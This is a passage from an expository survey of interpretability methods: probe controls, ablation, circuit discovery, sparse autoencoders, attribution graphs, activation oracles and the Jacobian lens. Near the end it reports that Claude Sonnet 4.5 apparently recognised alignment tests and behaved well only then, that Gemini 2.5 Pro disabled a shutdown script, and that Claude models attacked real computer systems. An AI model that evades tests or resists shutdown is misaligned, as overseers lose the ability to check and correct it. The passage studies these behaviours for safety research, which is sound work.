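A good control therefore has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer correctly without writing the reasoning out. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26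 for Qwen 2.5 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

Each control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect. In the XOR example, a probe can fit any random labelling of the four inputs, so its selectivity is zero. That is a good reason to distrust a probe that reads the random unit h, but selectivity would also be zero if training had built a unit that computes ab to find XOR. To tell these cases apart, we would have to compare the network with its untrained version and then interfere with the unit to see whether the output depends on it.

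### Important features can look small

Researchers who don't know which property to probe for often start with the strongest patterns in the activations. This assumes that a network represents important features strongly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption by training small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

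The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new lists. In the last layer before the output, where the network only has to read off each answer, the easy feature explained over half of the variation in the activations and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the two strongest patterns in these activations showed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone could easily conclude from this plot that the network computed only that feature.

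The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate steps, which spreads the signal over more dimensions. When they taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the hard feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

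*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look especially similar to one another either. Some of the apparent convergence between large models could therefore come from easy features they all share.

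The same result also shows a limit of the reverse test for probes. The hard feature would score about 5% on that test, even though the network has learned it and half of the network's outputs depend on it.

There is no simple correction. Scaling every direction to the same size would make weak features visible, but it would also enlarge the noise. For example, if a network has two yes-or-no outputs, only two dimensions of its last layer can matter, and scaling would make all the others equally prominent. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. Schiffman's algorithmic cores partly address the problem by weighting each pattern by its effect on the output, so that a weak signal with large output weights counts as much as a strong signal with small ones. This method requires researchers to choose in advance which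 outputs to explain.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it. This check would have immediately revealed the missing feature in their small networks. It is much harder to do for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what the model does.

A system can compute with a variable without representing it in any form that standard tools would find. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, proves this with an extreme case. Every intermediate result looks like noise to anyone without the key, even when the calculation is ordinary addition. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way because the method is very slow.

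### Interventions that create impossible states

Interchange interventions avoid some of these problems because they test what the network uses. But they assume that the network processes altered activations the same way as normal ones. Suppose a layer's normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and we combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is off the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal set unless the normal activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. In its experiments, three common methods, including distributed alignment search, also produced activations outside the normal set.

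Some of these changes are harmless. In the adding network with activations of 2a + b and a + 2b, we can change (10, 11) to (15, 6). No pair of positive numbers produces (15, 6), but the output depends only on the sum of the activations, so it is still 7.

Others are misleading. Suppose the next layer after the circle has a unit that computes x + y − 1.5, or zero if that is negative. On the circle, x + y is never more than about 1.41, so the unit is always off, but it turns on at (1, 1). If the unit then pushes the output towards the answer we expected, the experiment will seem to confirm an algorithm that the network never uses on real inputs.

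One remedy is to check each altered activation before trusting the result. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far an activation lies from the average, relative to the normal spread, and flags distances above 2. If normal activations are spread evenly around our circle, (1, 1) has a distance of exactly 2 and the centre has a distance of zero, so neither is flagged, although no normal activation lies at either point. The library then treats a flagged activation as harmful if it changes the output substantially, but changing a variable that the network really uses should do that too.

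Another remedy is to keep the altered activations close to normal ones. Researchers have done this by adding a penalty while learning the alignment map, which reduced the divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that the penalty reduces divergence in general and doesn't target the harmful part. It also describes a method that trains a separate model of normal activations and uses it to move altered activations back towards normal ones. The result then depends on this second model, which may represent normal activations inaccurately.

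*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* tests which checks work by adding artificial pathways to real models. These pathways do nothing on the ordinary test prompts, so if an intervention works through one of them, the researchers know it succeeded for the wrong reason. Tests of such checks usually lack known answers like these, though natural dormant pathways may look different from the artificial ones. Makelov and colleagues showed that dormant pathways can mislead interventions, but Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

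### Removing a neuron or replacing its value

A simpler experiment, called ablation, is to disable part of a network and see what goes wrong. Researchers have to choose a value to replace the missing activation, and Yavuz found that this choice can reverse the experiment's conclusion.

The experiment used a small Qwen model that chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

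Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical size of about 2.5 and a typical variation of only about 0.1. They acted as a constant that later layers relied on, so setting them to zero disrupted the model without removing any information about a particular capital.

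Replacing a neuron's value with values from other inputs is therefore a better test of what it contributes to a specific answer than setting it to zero. The measured effect isn't always smaller. For neurons selected for the two-step questions, such as the one about *The Lion King*, values from other questions did about as much damage as zeros. The result also depends on which other inputs we choose. A neuron that encodes "this question is about a capital" would seem unimportant if all the replacements came from questions about capitals, but might seem very important if they came from questions about cookery.

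Mahale measured how much such choices affect the kind of statement a company might submit to a regulator. For each circuit for the task with the two names, Mahale produced a short description of its size and the layers that contributed most. Two analyses led to different descriptions 73% of the time. Requiring the same scoring method reduced this to 59%, while requiring the same ablation method reduced it only to 70%. Many of the circuits performed poorly, so requiring a minimum accuracy would probably reduce the disagreement. A common standard would help analysts agree, but they could still all agree on the wrong mechanism.

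### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Even with perfect interventions, researchers would still have to decide which ones to try. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

A clever method might avoid trying every possible circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigated when this is possible for networks made of simple layers. They proved that finding a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. This means that no known method can solve every case without its running time growing extremely fast as the network gets larger. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has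 to be guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is probably even harder. In the XOR network with four hidden units, p, q, r and s, the unit p = a + b is enough to give the right answer on the input (1, 0), but on (1, 1) it gives the wrong answer without q to cancel it. A circuit can therefore look complete on the tested inputs and fail on others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that pass their tests often fail elsewhere.

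They propose an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to change the answer when removed. We can find one for a single input by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit is what remained just before the final removal, and the last neuron removed is the one known to matter. This takes at most one test per neuron, provided the answer changes by the time all the neurons are gone.

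If we remove p first in the XOR network and then r, the answer on (1, 0) changes at the second step. The quasi-minimal circuit is q, r and s. We know that r matters, but q and s are both zero on this input and contribute nothing. The method is fast because it isn't required to remove such units. Removing the units in another order could have returned p alone. Adolfi and colleagues think that common circuit searches, which also remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind. This would help explain why different searches return such different circuits for the same task.

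Claims about outputs are similarly hard to check when they cover every possible input, since nobody can run them all. But checking an output on one input takes a single run, whereas finding the smallest circuit for that one output can already be intractable. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues doubt that they do on the evidence so far. They think the single-input problem may still be manageable in practice, because researchers can translate it into a standard logic problem. Existing software often solves large cases of such problems, but it isn't guaranteed to finish.

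## What current instruments recover from large models

Nobody can test every subset of a model with billions of weights, so researchers rely on approximations. Most of their tools are themselves trained networks, and each depends on a guess about how the model stores or uses information.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A layer's activations | A short list of active features | Features add, and few are active at once |
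| Attribution graph | A prompt | A graph of features leading to the next token | A sparse substitute computes the way the model does |
| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights | Simple parts that add up to the weights | Each input needs only a few parts |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | A language model can learn to read activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation vector | A few paragraphs of description | Text that lets a second model rebuild the vector describes its content |
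| Jacobian lens | One activation vector | A ranked list of tokens | The model could put what it is reasoning with into words |

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is a strength that can't be negative. In the basic version, training minimises

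|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. Because the dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has dimensions, it could in principle separate features that are in superposition. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet and published the results on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread.

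The penalty also makes features appear weaker than they are. If a feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9. A worse distortion occurs when features appear together. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two dictionary entries, one for each feature, reconstruct a red square with a penalty of 2λ, but a single entry pointing diagonally between them reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. If red squares are common, training may therefore add an entry for "red square" even though the network represents colour and shape separately. Barez and colleagues list related faults, including duplicate features and "absorption", where a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases.

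Legible features don't show that a network has learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatically generated descriptions fitted the resulting features about as well as they fitted features from trained transformers. This can happen because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so an autoencoder can learn an easily labelled feature for "Tuesday" that reflects the text rather than anything the network computed.

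Retraining a sparse autoencoder gives a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3, differing only in their random initialization, shared about 30% of their features. If the layer has more features than a dictionary has entries, each dictionary could contain a different selection of them, so the features that weren't shared may still be correct. But researchers then can't treat one dictionary as the list of the model's variables, or conclude that the model lacks a feature because the dictionary does.

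The most practical test is whether the features help with another task. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The team expected classifiers built on a few legible features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for making a model forget information. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

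### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which try to trace these steps for a single prompt. The method replaces the small layered networks inside a transformer with a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the input of a computation and imitates the output, again using a few features at a time. The procedure is roughly as follows:

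1. Train the transcoder on many texts. The original model with the transcoder substituted in is the replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add.
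4. Discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from a graph like this.

After the second step, the replacement model matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. In the graph, the corrections appear as error nodes with nothing leading into them, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back.

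A graph that copies the model's attention patterns also doesn't explain how an induction head finds the earlier "Orla", which is the head's essential step. In July 2025, Anthropic published an extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The failures included long prompts and computations that mostly determine where the model attends.

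A transcoder can also produce the right output by a method the model doesn't use, according to another Anthropic note from July 2025. Suppose a layer computes the absolute values of x and y, and the input (1, 1) is very common in the data. A transcoder that copied the layer's method would need two active features for this input, one for each number. It could reduce its sparsity penalty by adding a single feature that recognises (1, 1) and supplies both answers. Anyone reading the graph would then think the network had memorised a case that it actually calculates. This mistake would seriously mislead a theory of how algorithms form. Reconstruction error can be low despite it, but interventions on the original model can reveal it if they include inputs near (1, 1).

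### Parameter decomposition

Some researchers would rather split the weights than the activations. They argue that activations reflect the data as well as the network, while the weights are what carries out the computation. The mixed adding network, with activations of 2a + b and a + 2b, shows why this could matter. Its first layer of weights is the sum of two simple parts:

- One gives both units 1.5(a + b).
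- The other adds 0.5(a − b) to the first unit and subtracts it from the second.

On the input (3, 4), the part of the activations that depends on a + b sets both units to 10.5, and the part that depends on a − b changes them to 10 and 11. The output is a third of the units' sum, so it is 7 either way. Deleting the a − b part never changes the answer, so the network only needs to compute a + b. A sparse autoencoder would also have to account for a − b, because the activations vary with it.

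In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues described stochastic parameter decomposition, a practical version of the idea. It splits every weight matrix into many parts, each of which reads one direction and writes to one direction. A small additional network predicts which parts a given input needs. Training weakens the other parts by random amounts and penalises both any change in the output and the number of parts in use. Because the parts have to add up to the original weights, the decomposition can leave little unexplained.

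The method takes a lot of compute, and most tests have used toy networks with known answers. In November 2025, Christensen and Riggs extended it to transformers. It recovered the two expected steps in a small induction-head model and located parts of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) that handle concepts such as golf. This is far from a full decomposition of GPT-2, which is itself tiny by current standards.

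### Asking another model

The newest tools produce ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, usually from a copy of itself. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v to the oracle's own activations h:

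h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The formula scales v to the length of h, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers. This also discards the original length of v, so an oracle given one vector at a time could not read the recurrent networks that stored a symbol's position in the vector's length.

The oracles trained on about a million examples, in which they answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or predicted the words before or after the given activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on fine-tuned models with secrets. These tests required generalisation, because the oracles' training included no activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, 20 versions of a Gemma model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Oracles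 matched or beat the best competing method on three of four auditing tasks.

An oracle can give a fluent answer even when the activations don't contain one, because language models learn to produce plausible text. Even a correct answer may reveal little, because the oracle might reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer as any reader of the prompt would, a problem known as text inversion. An oracle can also give an answer too vague to be proven wrong.

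Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove these habits through training. They had another model split a passage of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from the activations from that half. With this and other changes, the oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, though it still invented them often.

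Asking repeatedly helps more. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight samples agreed on, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. The rule works here because researchers know the words and can measure the error rate. If an oracle had a consistent bias, its answers would also agree, even when they were wrong.

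One such bias can hide information that the oracle has. Oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on a test for flattery was 50%, no better than chance. Yet their relative preference for "Yes" over "No" separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.83, where chance is 0.5. For narrow questions, simple linear probes did at least as well as oracles trained specifically for the task. Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

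### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes this need by training two models together. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for reducing the squared error of the reconstruction. The descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after an initial stage of training to imitate text summaries, and 60–80% after further training.

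*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that the objective doesn't require the description to be true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text never mentions. The name is false but still useful, because it points the second model towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more generally that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

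They therefore use several other checks:

- They compare claims about the text with the text itself. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones.
- They paraphrase the description or translate it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models weren't relying on a private code.
- They edit the description, rebuild the vector and add the difference to the model's activations. When a description said that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit", changing it to "mouse" altered the rhyme about half the time.
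- They look for the same mechanism with another tool. In one case a rigged calculator returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491. An attribution graph showed features for "ends with 91" before the calculator ran.

The first check covers only claims about the input. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be compared with any text, and their error rate could be higher or lower. To test these claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how realistic a scenario looked and checked that descriptions mentioning a test became more or less common as expected. This is better evidence for the average over many descriptions than for any single one.

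### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. Its predecessor, the logit lens, takes a middle layer's activations and applies the weights that normally turn the final activations into token scores. This assumes that both layers encode information in the same directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from 2026, corrects for the difference. If we change a middle-layer activation slightly, the final activations at the same position and later ones change too. The Jacobian is the table of these slopes, and the method averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts. With J for the average and W for the output weights, the score for each token comes from

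W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, but it can also remove a variable that matters in every prompt. Suppose a network adds column by column, and a carry changes the next digit from 3 to 4 in one prompt and from 7 to 8 in another. Each time, the carry raises the new digit's score and lowers the old one's. If all digits are equally common, each digit's score rises as often as it falls, and the average effect is zero. The lens would miss this carry unless the carry also made the model more likely to output a word such as "carry".

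The paper tested the lens by suppressing its directions. Models still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning, so at least some reasoning depends on those directions. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

Anthropic also published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which include Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the paper's main claims and says the lens should be useful for generating hypotheses during audits. However, the forum post *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This may be because GPT-2 does little of the silent reasoning that the lens is meant to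 show, but the result is still a reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

Part of the noise comes from positions with erratic slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version from October, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also traces effects backwards through the network differently and filters out spurious tokens. They report early results in which it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

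### Detecting a state and explaining a procedure

Even if one of these tools could detect, without error, whenever a language model was carrying a 1 when adding, we still wouldn't know whether the model compares the digits' sum with ten or looks up pairs of digits, or why training produced that method.

Tools that produce verbal descriptions mainly detect which quantities are present in a model, and sparse autoencoders also list what is present. Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition address how the model gets from one quantity to the next. But each attribution graph covers only one prompt, so to find an algorithm that covers all prompts, someone has to propose a general rule and test it on new inputs.

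A detector can still help explain where a behaviour came from. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The natural language autoencoder showed that the model represented "Russian" long before it wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This finding identifies the cause in the data but doesn't explain how gradient descent turned those examples into a mechanism for guessing a user's native language. A theory of algorithm formation would add that explanation.

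### Two teams change course

A detector may be enough for many safety purposes, which is largely why two leading teams have changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals.

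The first example in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

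The team's other reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features, but couldn't say how much a given improvement mattered. Complete reverse engineering still seemed a long way off, though the team didn't rule it out.

Anthropic's team had pursued the same ambition for longer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not to make them its main defence. The need for such work had also become more urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output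 reveals less, and after Claude models attacked real computer systems, investigators had to find out what the models had been "thinking". The team continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

### The case for full accounts

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new approach, arguing that if every project has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they produce understanding. One reply to the DeepMind post objects that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by its expected uses. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

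Evidence that full accounts are becoming easier would be a better argument, and several studies from late 2026 offer some. They return to individual neurons, which most of the field had abandoned because so many respond to unrelated things. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, blames much of this on the architecture of the early image classifier that researchers studied most. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99–100% did in a model with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in far larger models too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons were sparse and that short descriptions helped predict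 when they would fire.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so an output with no consistent effect on any word would be hard to interpret this way.

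If these results hold up, researchers could study a model's own parts instead of a second network that might compute differently. They would still have to work out what the parts do together. Nikankin and colleagues could interpret individual arithmetic neurons, but that didn't settle whether the neurons carry out a general procedure.
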